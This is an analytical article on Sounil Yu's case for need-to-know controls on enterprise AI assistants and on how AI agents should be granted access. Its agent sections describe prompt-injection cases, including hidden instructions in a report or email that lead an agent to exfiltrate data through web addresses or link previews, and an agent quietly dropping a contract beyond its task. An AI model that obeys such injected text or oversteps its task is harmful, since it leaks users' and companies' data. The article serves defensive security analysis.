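# Sounil Yu on access control and identity for AI agents

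## Yu's case for controlling knowledge as well as files

Sounil Yu is an American computer security researcher. He argues that companies which connect AI systems to their internal documents need a new kind of access control that covers what information the system gives each person as well as which files it can open. His best-known earlier work is the Cyber Defense Matrix, a grid of five security functions (identify, protect, detect, respond, recover) and five classes of asset (devices, applications, networks, data, users). He recalls in Black Hat MEA's *Bringing clarity to chaos* that he devised it as chief security scientist at Bank of America because vendors described their products in such overlapping language that he struggled to compare them. In 2023 he co-founded Knostic with Gadi Evron to sell the kind of control he argues for, and the company had raised a further $11 million by March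 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Knostic raises $11M to strengthen enterprise AI security with need-to-know access controls* (2025). Yu therefore has a commercial interest in the argument, though it is less direct than it once was, because by mid-2026 both products listed on Knostic's home page were for securing AI agents, which are systems that choose and carry out steps such as searches and code edits to complete a task.

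Access control is the set of rules and mechanisms that decide who or what may use a resource. Authentication establishes who is asking, usually with a password or a token. Authorization determines whether that person or program may do what they asked to do. Least privilege means giving a person or program only the permissions its task requires, so a payroll clerk can open the payroll folder but not the source code. Need-to-know, an older rule familiar from military secrecy, lets people learn only what their work requires, whatever their clearance or file permissions. An officer with a top-secret clearance, for example, isn't entitled to read about every secret operation. Most companies apply least privilege through permissions on folders, sites and mailboxes. They have largely left need-to-know to the discretion of employees, who understand without a written rule that they should not chat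 about next month's layoffs.

An enterprise assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot or Glean connects a large language model to a company's own documents. When an employee asks a question, the software searches the company's material, leaving out whatever that employee has no permission to open. For Microsoft customers, Knostic lists Teams, SharePoint, Outlook and OneDrive among the sources searched. The software then gives the model the question and the most relevant passages, and the model writes an answer from them. In this basic design, the software checks permissions during the search and applies no further rule to determine which of the possible answers suits that employee.

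Yu uses the term "oversharing" for cases where an assistant tells a user something the user should not learn, even if it broke no file permission. In a 2024 post on Knostic's blog announcing the company, Evron asked readers to imagine an intern who asks about expected layoffs or a coming merger and gets the same answer as the chief executive.

### The pyramid and its controls

Yu explains the problem with the data, information, knowledge and wisdom (DIKW) pyramid, which is much older than these products. It stacks four kinds of content, each of which adds context to the one below. *Merging Mental Models Part 4*, an October 2024 post on Knostic's blog, illustrates the pyramid with the weather. The number 32 is data, and 32°F is information because the unit identifies the number as a temperature. "It's freezing" is knowledge, and the advice to wear a jacket is wisdom. The post has no personal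 byline, but Yu is probably its author, since he announces it in *Merging Mental Models Part 3* as the next instalment of his series.

Yu had already used the pyramid in February 2024, in slides for the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The slides, *The Limits of Data Security in the Age of LLMs*, list a typical technology for each layer and, for the lower three, a typical basis for security controls.

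| Layer | Weather example | Typical technology | Basis of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 32 | Databases, websites | Specific files, datastores, sites, repositories |
| Information | 32°F | Google, SharePoint | Patterns, classifications, tags |
| Knowledge | It is freezing | ChatGPT, Copilot | Need-to-know |
| Wisdom | Wear a jacket | A human being | None given |

The first two kinds of control are routine. A company restricts a folder to the finance team, or it runs software that looks for anything formatted like a credit card number and blocks documents tagged "Confidential". Unlike these, a need-to-know rule has to take into account what the reader is trying to do, because a lawyer working on a merger should be able to read a sentence about it that a colleague down the corridor should not.

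### The argument

Yu gave the fullest version in a keynote in December 2024. Taken together with the slides, Yu, in *New Paradigms for the Next Era of Security and AI*, argues roughly as follows:

1. An assistant is useful because it combines material from many sources into an answer, and in doing so produces knowledge.
2. Controls on files and labels take material away before the assistant can combine it, which leaves the knowledge in fragments.
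3. So when a company tightens those controls to reduce harm, it also makes the assistant less useful.
4. So the control belongs at the knowledge level, on what the assistant tells a given user.

The first step rests on a comparison with networks. A flat network has no internal partitions, so anyone who gets in can reach every machine. Yu says an assistant flattens a company's "knowledge space" in the same way, making meeting notes and project updates easy to find, along with everything hazardous that the same permissions cover. The usual response is to fix the permissions or classify the documents, which Yu describes as squeezing the bottom of the pyramid, and this also shrinks the value of the model. He grants that the human side of data governance, such as assigning roles and responsibilities, carries over to the knowledge layer, but says the technical controls do not.

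Milovanovic's *AI Discretion*, a May 2025 post on Knostic's blog, reports the same reasoning and explains the mechanism in more detail. A model cut off from relevant material can still answer, but it misses the connections that companies bought the assistant to find. The remedy it describes is to limit what the AI shares without restricting what it can see or infer.

Step 4 does not follow from step 3 alone. Yu also needs controls on answers to withhold fewer useful facts from people than controls on files would, which is reasonable to expect. A planning document might contain nine facts that a project manager needs and a tenth about a coming layoff. With a permission on the file, the manager sees either all ten facts or none. A control on the answer could in principle share the nine and withhold the tenth. The company could get the same result by moving the layoff into a separate file, but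 few companies would do that by hand across several million documents, and it would not help where a user can work out the secret from documents that are individually harmless.

The core of the argument, which concerns how precisely each control can restrict information, is sound. The argument also assumes that someone can specify which facts the manager needs, and that software can then recognise the tenth fact whenever it appears in an answer.

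### Is the pyramid sound, or only convenient?

The keynote version of Yu's argument relies heavily on a drawing of a pyramid whose upper layers narrow when its base is squeezed. An assistant doesn't necessarily lose value in the same way when it has fewer files, because the effect depends on which files are removed. A company that removes ten thousand obsolete drafts from the search may well get better answers.

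Writers on knowledge management also criticize the hierarchy. A 2014 journal paper, *Models metaphors and symbols for information and knowledge systems*, warns that building such systems on the hierarchy may lead to poor design, and notes that many critics dispute the presumption that a system which processes enough data will arrive at information and then at knowledge. The paper is less critical of the hierarchy as a simple representation. cloudstreet-dev's *Knowledge vs Information vs Data* is an unsigned online guide and so a weak authority, but readers can check its objection themselves. To read the number 37.4 as a server's temperature in Celsius, someone must already know what the field records and in which unit, so turning data into information requires some information to begin with. The guide also cites a survey in which Chaim Zins found no consensus among information scientists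 on what the four words mean.

Access control raises a more specific problem, because a file does not correspond to a single layer. A memo announcing that the company will close its Leeds office in June is a file, but what a reader learns from it is the sort of thing Yu wants to protect as knowledge. A permission on the memo already protects that knowledge. The line between layers is also unclear in the slides, which list SharePoint as an information technology but count controls on sites and repositories as data security. A SharePoint site seems to fall under both.

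Yu might concede most of this. He likes to quote the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful, and he admits in *Merging Mental Models Part 1* that models "can also limit our thinking". He could also make the stronger reply that his argument doesn't depend on the pyramid. Permissions attach to containers such as files, folders and sites. An assistant's answer draws on several containers and isn't stored in any of them, so a rule about containers doesn't settle what the answer may include. This argument doesn't need four layers or an agreed definition of wisdom. The pyramid is a convenient way to introduce the point, but it becomes a liability when someone treats it as proof that file permissions guard only raw data.

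### Do file controls fail, or fall short?

Yu claims on one slide that controls centred on data and information "will fail in the age of LLMs", and on the next makes the much smaller claim that anything other than a knowledge-centred control "will be suboptimal". SANS, a security training organisation, also used mild wording when it advertised a webcast on Knostic's approach, describing traditional data governance as "no longer sufficient".

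The trade-off supports the milder claims. Every access control gives up some use to prevent some harm. The trade-off would amount to failure only if no setting of the permissions were acceptable to a company, and neither the slides nor the keynote offers a measurement that would show this. The closest evidence is a figure that Milovanovic attributes to Yu, that 70 per cent of enterprises stall in deploying Copilot and other AI tools because of oversharing. Milovanovic names no survey behind the number. Even if it is right, a stalled deployment shows that a company distrusts its current permissions, and repairing them might be enough.

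Sometimes correcting a file's permissions is enough. SC Media's *AI Is Oversharing and Leaking Data*, the page for a podcast segment with Yu that Knostic sponsored, describes assistants that speed up the discovery of "improperly secured sensitive files". Suppose a salary spreadsheet sits in a folder open to the whole company because somebody chose the wrong sharing option years ago. An assistant makes that mistake easier to exploit, but correcting the permission fixes it without taking away anything other employees need for their work. Yu's trade-off arises with files that people do need but that also contain, or help to reveal, things they should not learn.

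His historical example has a similar gap. In the keynote he recalls Facebook's Graph Search, which let people search for what their friends had in common, from favourite restaurants to voting patterns, and he says that no technical control on the data could affect what people could infer from the search. But Facebook applied each member's privacy settings to the search, so hiding a "like" removed it from other people's results. That control was crude, and members who used it gave up the pleasure of sharing the "like" with the people it was hidden from. The example shows the same trade-off, but it doesn't show that controls on data had no effect.

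The best defence of Yu is that assistants make both loose and tight permissions more harmful. An overly generous permission used to do little harm, because an employee had to know that a file existed and go looking for it. Now an idle question may be enough to expose its contents. Restrictions also do more harm than before, since much of what the company is paying for is the breadth of material an assistant can use. Permissions that worked tolerably for people browsing folders can therefore be both too loose and too tight for an assistant. This seems right, and it is a good reason to add a control but not to drop the existing ones.

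Yu's firewall analogy supports the same conclusion. In the third *Merging Mental Models* post, he recounts how companies made do with firewalls that worked on network addresses and connections until web applications spread in the late 1990s and created demand for application-layer firewalls. The newer firewalls did not make the older ones pointless. Knostic takes a similar approach with its own product, which it says labels sensitive content and lets file owners judge whether a file is overshared. In July 2026, Knostic was still offering its platform on Microsoft's marketplace as an enhancement to Microsoft's sensitivity labels and data loss prevention rules.

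Milovanovic goes further than Yu does in the slides or the keynote, suggesting that a company with good output controls can trust AI with "full data access". Those controls would then be the only barrier, and they would have to recognise sensitive information in whatever words the model produced. If the search never retrieved the file, the assistant could not quote from it, however the question was phrased.

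Some evidence suggests that the model itself should not do that job. Chaudhuri (2025), in *Privacy and Security Challenges in AI Agents*, reports that agents in a benchmark called AgentDAM leaked sensitive information irrelevant to their tasks, and that system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, did not effectively prevent this. This is evidence against any scheme that relies on instructing the model to withhold sensitive information. It is weaker evidence against Knostic's design, in which a separate filter can apply rules for each user and topic, though neither Yu nor Milovanovic gives an error rate for such a filter. If only six people need a merger file, a permission naming those six is the safer rule.

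## Deciding what a user needs to know

Milovanovic uses an example to show how a secret can leak even when a company has restricted access to every document that states it. Suppose executives are planning layoffs and have told nobody else. HR books a series of meetings, the office manager orders fewer laptops, and someone uploads a new floor plan with fewer desks. None of these records is secret, and many employees have good reason to open each one. An assistant that reads all three could still tell a curious engineer that layoffs are coming.

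Milovanovic also gives a plainer version, in which the layoffs appear in a planning document that the user has permission to open. The company can fix that by narrowing the permission. It can't fix the floor-plan version the same way, because the people who sit on that floor need the plan. Milovanovic, in *Enterprise AI Oversharing*, says Knostic deals with both problems: permissions that someone set incorrectly, and properly secured files that "still enable harmful deductions". (Confusingly, Milovanovic also applies the word "oversharing" there to employees who paste company secrets into ChatGPT, which is a different problem.)

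Undersharing is the opposite failure: the assistant withholds an answer from someone whose work depends on it. The facilities manager who has to plan the smaller office needs to know how many people will be in it. According to the episode notes for Security You Should Know's *Stopping AI Oversharing with Knostic* (2025), a podcast interview with Yu that Knostic sponsored, limiting what a model can read risks undersharing, and the company looks for cases of it. These cases are harder to notice than leaks. A leaked layoff plan causes an uproar, but an employee who gets an incomplete answer may never learn that a better one existed.

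### Deciding and enforcing

Milovanovic separates policy decision, which determines what a user should know, from policy enforcement, which makes the system follow that decision. According to Milovanovic, most companies have only enforcement. Their systems start from existing folders and access rights, and nobody has worked out what a person in a given role needs to know.

A folder's permissions record somebody's decision about the folder as a whole, perhaps made years ago by whoever created it, but the system doesn't record the reason. When an assistant uses the folder's contents to answer questions, nobody can look up whether the person who shared it meant to include the information about the layoffs.

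Two of Milovanovic's sample questions show the difference. A test would show whether an HR coordinator *can* see the product roadmap, but somebody at the company has to decide whether a marketing intern *should* know next quarter's earnings targets.

### Knostic's method

Knostic describes its method across several product pages, which fit together roughly like this:

1. Choose a user to imitate. The software loads employees' roles and permissions. According to Knostic's *What We Do*, a company without well-defined roles can use departments, or start with a profile that has no permissions at all.
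2. Ask questions as that user. Knostic's *Root out knowledge oversharing* describes hundreds of them, such as a request to summarise sensitive contracts with a particular supplier. They come from a stock of sensitive topics, including pay, mergers and legal disputes, so the company doesn't have to list its secrets first.
3. Trace each answer to the Teams channel, OneDrive folder or SharePoint library that it came from.
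4. Repair the source, by changing a permission or a label or by asking someone to review who has access. Then ask the questions again.
5. Limit the answers themselves, with rules for each user and topic that a separate filter, or "AI firewall", can apply.

The first four steps make a sensible audit, which a company could want without accepting Yu's claims about knowledge. The audit shows which file was produced by a particular question from a particular type of user. But the repairs in step 4 mostly act on files and labels, the controls that Yu considers insufficient. They work for the planning document. In the floor-plan case, the trace leads back to three harmless records, and restricting any of them takes it away from people who use it.

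That leaves inference to step 5. Yu told SiliconANGLE that traditional controls "limit our options to just allowing or denying access", while need-to-know rules let a company adapt an answer to the reader. Knostic's *Real-Time Knowledge Controls* gives the example of finance staff who see numbers and interns who see abstracts. SecurityWeek's *Knostic Secures $11 Million to Rein in Enterprise AI Data Leakage, Oversharing* describes "sanitized answers" that stay useful without the confidential details. In the layoffs case, the facilities manager might get a headcount for each floor, and the engineer might get only the new seating plan.

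Reshaping has an advantage over refusing, because a refusal can reveal the secret. If the assistant declines to discuss layoffs only when there are some, an employee can learn about them by asking. In *Enterprise AI Oversharing*, Milovanovic suggests that a filter replace a forbidden answer with a warning, but that would also reveal the layoffs unless the same warning appeared when there were none. However, a reader who gets a reshaped answer may not realise that anything is missing, and may act on incomplete information.

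### Users who dance around a topic

A user who can't ask about layoffs can try to infer the answer by asking about desks, then laptops, then the HR department's calendar. Milovanovic credits Yu with the idea of detecting this behaviour, which Yu calls "dancing around". The system monitors the series of questions and flags a user who seems to be circling a forbidden topic. Knostic's *What We Do* describes a related search of past Copilot sessions for unusual interactions.

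The idea is reasonable, but it could produce far more false alarms than correct ones. In a company of 10,000 people where ten are trying to uncover the layoff plan, a detector that catches nine of them and wrongly flags one per cent of everyone else would flag about 109 people, 100 of them innocent. Many of those would be people like the office manager, who regularly asks about desks and laptops. The detector would also miss the engineer who asks one honest question about the floor plan and learns more than expected.

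Milovanovic doesn't say where Yu used the phrase, but does cite Yu's appearance on the Down the Security Rabbit Hole podcast, giving the episode's title as "AI Discretion and the Oversharing Problem" and its date as 13 March 2025. The podcast's own listing has it as episode 654, *Can We Teach Machines Discretion?* Yu's SC Media podcast episode on oversharing has the 13 March date, so Milovanovic may have confused the two.

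### What the rule would need as inputs

Context-aware authorization depends on role, task, purpose and circumstances at the time of the request, and someone has to supply that information. *Enterprise AI Oversharing* describes checking what work the user is doing and whether the context justifies the answer, and *Real-Time Knowledge Controls* adds projects and regulatory zones. SANS mentioned "intent-aware access policies" when advertising its webcast with Yu.

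| Input | Who could supply it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Role | HR records | Two people with the same title do different work |
| Task | A manager, or project software | Tasks change faster than anyone records them |
| Purpose | The user, or a guess from the question | Users can lie, and guesses can be wrong |
| Earlier questions | The assistant's logs | The company has to keep and study what employees ask |

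Role is the easiest of these to obtain but the least informative. A rule based on role can distinguish the engineer from the facilities manager, but not two lawyers when only one is working on the merger. The software would need a record of each lawyer's current task, and most companies have no reliable record of who is working on what this week.

### Who writes the rules?

SiliconANGLE reports that Knostic derives need-to-know levels automatically from existing permissions and role descriptions. This saves a lot of work, but it is partly circular. If the salary folder has been open to everyone for years, the permissions suggest that everyone needs to know salaries. Comparing colleagues' permissions would catch some errors, such as one accountant having access to the engineering plans, but not a folder wrongly open to the whole company.

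In the product pages, people make the harder judgements. File owners can decide whether a file is overshared, and the company can add its own topics after seeing the first results. But the owner of a floor plan doesn't know that it helps reveal a layoff, and can't find out without learning about the layoff. A company can avoid this problem with a standing rule on layoffs in general, written in a year when none are planned.

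In interviews, Yu prefers to speak of discretion. "But these AI systems can't keep a secret," he told Virginia Business' *Knostic raises $16m to secure generative AI data* (2025), adding that Knostic helps ensure that language models "can exercise discretion". He discussed the same theme on security podcasts that year. Resilient Cyber's *The Intersection of AI and Need-to-Know* (2025) covered the difficulties of applying the need-to-know rule to language models. On *How To Make Your AI Less Chatty*, he and host G Mark Hardy discussed "knowledge segmentation", which means dividing up what a company knows according to who needs it. But the software Yu described to Virginia Business applies rules about what employees should see, based on their role. A discreet person can also handle cases that the rules don't cover.

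To deal with stale rules, Knostic's *Security Control Feedback Loop* promises automatic retests as documents and roles change. These will show when an answer breaks a rule, but not when the rule itself is out of date. For example, after a merger becomes public, a filter that still hides it from the sales team will pass every test for leaks.

### Learning the rules from people's choices

Software might instead learn what to permit from decisions that people have already made. Wu, Yang and colleagues tested a version of this for AI agents in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025). They recruited 205 adults in the United States through Prolific, a site that supplies research participants, and excluded two for invalid responses. Participants imagined training a personal assistant and answered 20 questions about which personal data it could share with tools such as a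 travel booking service. For each item of data, they could answer yes or no, and either make the answer permanent or have the assistant ask again next time. Five of the questions included data that the task didn't need.

They then built a predictor from the 7,563 permanent answers that 181 of the participants gave. It combined a language model, which was given a person's earlier choices, with collaborative filtering, which shopping sites use to recommend what similar customers bought. The predictor matched people's choices 85.1 per cent of the time. On the 25.9 per cent of requests where it was most confident, it was right 94.4 per cent of the time.

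Participants said yes to 69 per cent of the requests in that set, so a program that always said yes would have been right 69 per cent of the time. With no record of a person's earlier choices, the predictor did slightly worse, at 66.9 per cent. Its accuracy rose to 77.7 per cent when it had answers to between one and four earlier queries. Even with the full record, it would have granted 15.2 per cent of the requests that people refused.

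This is good evidence that people's permission choices are fairly predictable. It is little help in deciding need-to-know, because Wu and colleagues asked people about their own data, while an employer has to decide what employees may learn about the company's. An intern would probably choose to see the layoff list, so a perfect predictor of the intern's choices would probably grant access. People also make poor choices about their own data, and a predictor that learns from those choices will learn the mistakes. No participant gave appropriate permissions throughout, and when participants mistook unnecessary data for necessary data, they shared it about 78 per cent of the time.

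The method might suit Knostic's file owners better, since their past approvals at least come from people with some authority over the files. Still, letting through 15 of every hundred requests that an owner would have refused might be tolerable for meeting notes, but not for merger documents. The study also found large differences within a single area of life. For travel tasks, participants gave standing permission for 51 per cent of the data that a weather tool requested, but only 18 per cent of the data requested by a cloud drive, which held things like passport scans. Rules based on broad categories, such as roles, would miss these differences.

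### Can a filter recognise every inference?

A topic filter can't stop a user from inferring sensitive information from harmless answers. If the assistant reports the floor plan on Monday, the laptop order on Tuesday and the meetings on Wednesday, the user can infer that layoffs are planned, but a filter on layoffs would block none of the answers because none mentions them. To prevent the inference, the assistant would have to withhold at least one harmless fact from someone entitled to it, which is undersharing.

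Databases have long had the same problem. Suppose a payroll system hides individual salaries but gives averages for groups. The average for a team of ten is $90,000, and for the nine members other than the manager it is $80,000. The totals are $900,000 and $720,000, so the manager earns $180,000, even though both queries obeyed the rule. The system's designer can do this arithmetic in advance and block the second query, but nobody can list all the ways in which floor plans, calendars and gossip might together reveal a layoff.

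Knostic does address inference. Its *Security Control Feedback Loop* page says that models can infer sensitive knowledge even when a company has implemented its other controls perfectly, and Knostic promises to flag answers that exceed a user's need-to-know "directly or through inference". That could work for conclusions the assistant states. But Knostic tests only a sample of possible questions. Its *The GenAI Knowledge Security Platform* advertises more than 20 question patterns for each type of user, which can expose leaks but can't show that there are no others. The company also offers to "slash false positives over time", so it evidently expects the software to flag some things wrongly, but the page gives no rate.

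Knostic's *Diagnosing Access-Control Weaknesses* gives an example that is less convincing than the layoffs example. Testers ask Copilot to list everyone who earns over $200,000, with their equity, and it assembles the list from "multiple safe snippets" although the company has labelled the files confidential. But a snippet that states someone's salary isn't safe. Unless the model inferred the figures, the problem is loose permissions on several files, which a company could fix.

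### How much would ordinary repairs remove?

This probably covers most of the oversharing that companies now worry about, although nobody seems to have measured it. Yu's figure of 70 per cent for stalled deployments doesn't help, because Milovanovic gives no source for it.

In July 2026 CoreView's *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* reported that a similar share of enterprises, 66 per cent, had delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear that it would expose confidential SharePoint data. Yu's figure was published in May 2025, so it can't have come from this research, and CoreView has an interest in the result because it sells software for managing Microsoft 365. Still, the research makes Yu's figure more believable as a rough estimate of how many companies hesitate.

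The survey also hints at why some companies delay Copilot. Among those that had delayed it, 48 per cent were highly concerned about anonymous SharePoint links, which let anyone holding the link open a file, compared with 14 per cent of those that had deployed it. A company can fix this by switching anonymous links off. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* also describes the results as largely a data governance problem, particularly in SharePoint. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot has access to three million sensitive data records per organization* reports supporting figures from the security company Concentric AI, which found that the organisations it studied held an average of nearly seven million records more than ten years old. Archiving those records would put a lot of material out of an assistant's reach without anyone having to decide what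 each user needs to know.

Oversharing does not explain every stalled deployment. In an earlier Gartner survey, only 6 per cent of respondents had finished a pilot and were moving to a large-scale deployment. Gartner named oversharing and security as significant concerns, but it also reported that 72 per cent struggled to fit Copilot into their daily routines. Forrester's *The Copilot Reality Check* describes an Australian bank that ran pilots with a few hundred licences to assess adoption and cost as well as the state of its data.

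*Enterprise AI Oversharing* says that employees at many of Knostic's clients have been able to infer strategic secrets by asking harmless-looking questions, but it gives no count and describes no particular case. Knostic already asks the same questions before and after a repair, so it could report what share of the leaks disappears once the permissions are right. The leaks that remained would be the ones that need a control on answers.

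## Whose authority an AI agent should use

Unlike an assistant that only answers questions, an AI agent can take the next step itself, such as emailing a summary, editing a spreadsheet or ordering laptops. It needs access to other systems to do this, and somebody has to decide whether it uses the user's permissions, its own, or a combination of the two.

Yu has discussed agents in public, but most available accounts are by other people. The host's summary of Scrut's undated podcast *Securing agentic AI ecosystems* lists "identity hardening" and firm limits on what agents can "decide, see, and share" among the topics. Goldberg's *AI Supply Chain Risks*, a November 2025 post on Knostic's blog, summarises a webinar by Yu on coding agents but doesn't discuss whose credentials an agent should use. The comparison below therefore applies Yu's argument to that question and isn't his stated view.

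### Three ways to give an agent access

The easiest arrangement is impersonation, in which the agent receives the user's own access token, a piece of data that a program presents with each request in place of a password. Other systems then can't distinguish the agent from the user. Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) warns that an attacker who takes over such an agent can do everything the token allows. Logs also attribute the agent's actions to the user, so if the agent deletes a file, the user can't prove that the agent did it.

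Alternatively, the agent can have its own account, with its own name and permissions. This suits jobs that outlast a user's session. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the online identity standards group OpenID Foundation, gives the example of an agent that spends days or weeks setting up a new employee's hardware, HR record and benefits. But an account that stays active for weeks is a good target for attackers. Its permissions also don't depend on who is asking, so an employee who can't open a file can ask an agent with access to open it.

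With delegation, the agent uses part of the user's authority and the record shows both of them. South describes how to do this with OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may see your calendar. Once the user agrees, an authorization server issues a token made up of named fields. The `sub` field (for "subject") names the user, and a second field, `act` ("actor") or `azp` ("authorized party"), names the agent. A simplified token for summarising a sales report might contain:

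| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` | priya | The user who delegated the authority |
| `act` | sales-agent | The agent making the request |
| `scope` | read the sales report | What the agent may do |
| `exp` | 3 p.m. today | When the token stops working |

The system that holds the report can then apply its rules to both the agent and Priya, and it will log that the agent read the report on Priya's behalf.

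If the agent passes part of the job to a second agent, it should pass on less authority than it has. The two main ways to do this are to ask the authorization server for a narrower token, which keeps control in one place but adds a delay, or to use a newer kind of token, such as a Macaroon or a Biscuit, which the holder can narrow without contacting the server. The second method makes access hard to cancel, because a user who cuts off the first agent has no sure way to cancel the tokens it has already passed on. South suggests limiting the number of operations each credential allows, to reduce the damage that can be done before access is cancelled.

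Delegation isn't always possible. Some agents operate a browser by clicking and typing, and a website can hardly tell them apart from the user. South considers existing standards adequate for an agent using tools inside one company, but finds serious gaps when an agent works across several organisations.

### One task and four documents

Suppose Priya, a sales manager, asks an agent to summarise last quarter's sales report. She is allowed to read that report, her team's performance reviews and a customer's contract. The agent's own account can read the report, the contract and a plan to buy a rival company. The agent needs only the sales report for this task.

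| Arrangement | The agent can read | Beyond the task | The log names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | A, B, C | A, C | Priya |
| The agent's own account | B, C, D | C, D | The agent |
| Delegation, limited to what both may read | B, C | C | Both |
| Delegation, limited to the task | B | Nothing | Both |

With its own account, the agent could reveal the acquisition to Priya if she asked for everything relevant to next year's sales. The third row is what Red Hat calls a "permission intersection". It rules out A and D but not C, because neither Priya's permissions nor the agent's depend on what she asked for today. Naming both parties in the token doesn't by itself narrow the permissions, because the token could still carry all of Priya's. Least privilege requires limiting permissions to what the task needs.

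The difference matters most when someone attacks the agent. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system may follow them as if they came from its user. For example, the sales report might include a customer's comment telling the agent to email the performance reviews to an outside address. An agent impersonating Priya could do that, but one whose token covers only B can't read the reviews, even if it tries to follow the comment and nobody notices the attack. It might still send out B.

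However, people often can't know in advance what a task needs. Summarising a named report is simple, but if Priya asks why sales fell, the agent may need the customer's contract, and nobody will know that until it has read the report. South acknowledges that fixing permissions in advance fits badly with flexible agents, and describes two ways around this. Priya could approve a goal in plain language, which software would translate into specific permissions, although the software might misread her. Or the agent could pause when it needs C and send a request to her phone. That works for occasional requests, but South also describes an analyst who tells an agent to reallocate an advertising budget, which sets off hundreds of changes within seconds. Anyone asked to approve each change would soon stop reading the requests.

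### When an answer has several readers

Now suppose the agent has the narrowest token, which covers only B, and posts its summary in a channel that Priya shares with forty colleagues and two contractors. The contractors are not allowed to open B. Priya and the agent are both allowed to read B and post in the channel, so every permission check passes, but the contractors learn the sales figures from the summary.

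South describes a similar case in which a chief financial officer's agent answers questions in a chat channel and discloses salaries that only the officer is allowed to see. OAuth was designed for a program acting for one person, and it has no standard way to limit an answer to information that every reader is allowed to see.

*When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) proposes to fix this before the agent reads anything. Software would look up who is in the channel, work out which documents all of them may read, and give the agent a token for only those. In Priya's channel, the agent would never fetch B, and could offer to answer her privately. Kolhe leads product strategy for Okta's AI agents business, and Okta sells this kind of identity software, but the proposal is sensible.

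This would work well in a small team. In a company-wide channel, the presence of one contractor could reduce the permitted material to almost nothing, which is undersharing. The check also covers only the people in the channel when the agent answers, so someone who joins next week may be able to scroll back and read the summary. It also relies on the permissions being correct, and a salary folder may have been left open to the whole company by mistake. Yu's approach could do better in principle, because a control on the answer could let the agent tell the channel that sales rose in the north and send Priya the figures. That control would also have to take into account who was in the channel.

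Kolhe supports the proposal with four serious flaws that researchers disclosed in 2025, in software from Anthropic, Microsoft, ServiceNow and Salesforce. Kolhe argues that in all four, the software checked who could retrieve the data but not who would receive it. The ServiceNow flaw doesn't fit that description, because it was a failure of authentication that let an attacker pose as someone by knowing only their email address. In the other three, injected instructions made the software send data to an attacker's server. A check on channel members would not have covered that server unless it also counted web addresses as recipients.

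### Reading widely, then acting

These attacks are a bigger problem for the position Milovanovic attributes to Yu, that the AI should be allowed to read widely but limited in what it shares. That position assumes that a person is waiting for an answer and that a filter can inspect the answer first, but an agent can do harm before it writes one.

In the Microsoft case, known as EchoLeak, the attacker sent an email containing hidden instructions, and the victim didn't have to open it. Kolhe writes that Copilot retrieved the email along with the victim's files and encoded sensitive data in a web address that led to the attacker. The Anthropic case involved a program that connects agents to Slack, the workplace chat service. An agent could post a link containing stolen data, and Slack would deliver the data when it fetched the linked page to make a preview, even if nobody clicked. A filter that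 looks for salaries in an answer's wording could easily miss both attacks. Microsoft issued a fix, and Anthropic withdrew its program without patching it.

Agents can also go wrong without an attacker. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) lists errors that build up over a long task as another way an agent can act outside its intended scope. While renewing software licences, an agent that had read the acquisition plan might quietly drop the contract with the rival. It would have told nobody about the plan, but the rival might ask why it lost the contract.

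Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025) analyses the difficulty using a model of decision-making devised for fighter pilots, who repeatedly observe, orient, decide and act. Agents have to go through this loop with observations they can't trust. According to Goldberg, Yu's webinar used the same model to sort AI systems. Ordinary tools sense and act by rules that people wrote, AI agents also interpret what they sense, and "agentic AI" also chooses its own goals or sequences of steps. A need-to-know filter suits a machine that interprets and then reports to a person who decides, but it comes too late if the machine also decides. So Yu's account of agents, as Goldberg reports it, is a reason to change the rule for assistants before applying it to agents.

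A defender of Yu can reply that the check should come earlier and more often. An agent discloses information to the recipient when it sends an email, to the search company when it searches the web, and to everyone who can open the folder when it uploads a file. Software could apply the need-to-know test to each of these tool calls (requests an agent makes to other programs) and to each recipient, as well as to the final answer. South describes a suitable design, in which one component intercepts every request and another decides whether to allow it.

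This is a good reply to the problem of leaks, because it applies Yu's test of what each recipient needs to know wherever information leaves the agent. It doesn't help with an agent that deletes a folder, since nobody learns anything from the deletion. Preventing that takes ordinary permissions or a person's approval. Stanford University IT, for example, tells its users to require human approval for deletions and spending as well as for external messages. The filter would also have to recognise secrets encoded in a web address or implied by an unusually small order of laptops. It will miss some of these, and the loss will then depend on how much the agent could read.

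A company could keep some of the benefit of wide reading by splitting the job into two sessions. In the first, the agent reads broadly to find out why sales fell, but it can report only to Priya. She decides what to do, and the second session carries that out with a narrow token and without the material from the first. Yu's control would then apply where it fits best, between a machine and a person who is waiting for an answer. However, the work stops until Priya replies, which is reasonable for an investigation but not for a routine job that runs a hundred times a day.

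### Servers that don't ask who is calling

Checks on tool calls also depend on the programs that receive the calls. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to outside programs and data. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as a search of a customer database. If the server doesn't require a token, even one the company wrote carefully has no effect.

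Goldberg reports in *Exposing the Unseen* that Knostic researchers looking for unprotected servers in 2025 found 1,862 MCP servers on the open internet. They used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, with more than 100 filters for signs such as MCP's standard messages and usual web paths. They then checked 119 of the servers by hand, sending each a harmless request for a list of its tools. All 119 supplied the list without authentication. For ethical reasons, they didn't run any of the tools.

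The survey shows that unprotected servers were easy to find, but not how common they were among MCP servers in general. The team searched for servers that responded to an opening message without authentication, so it would tend to miss the well-protected ones. The survey also can't establish Goldberg's conclusion that every server the team discovered was insecure. The team checked about 6 per cent of them, and Goldberg doesn't explain how it chose those. A visible list of tools doesn't prove that a stranger could use them, or that the owner would mind. For example, a server that searches public documentation may be open on purpose.

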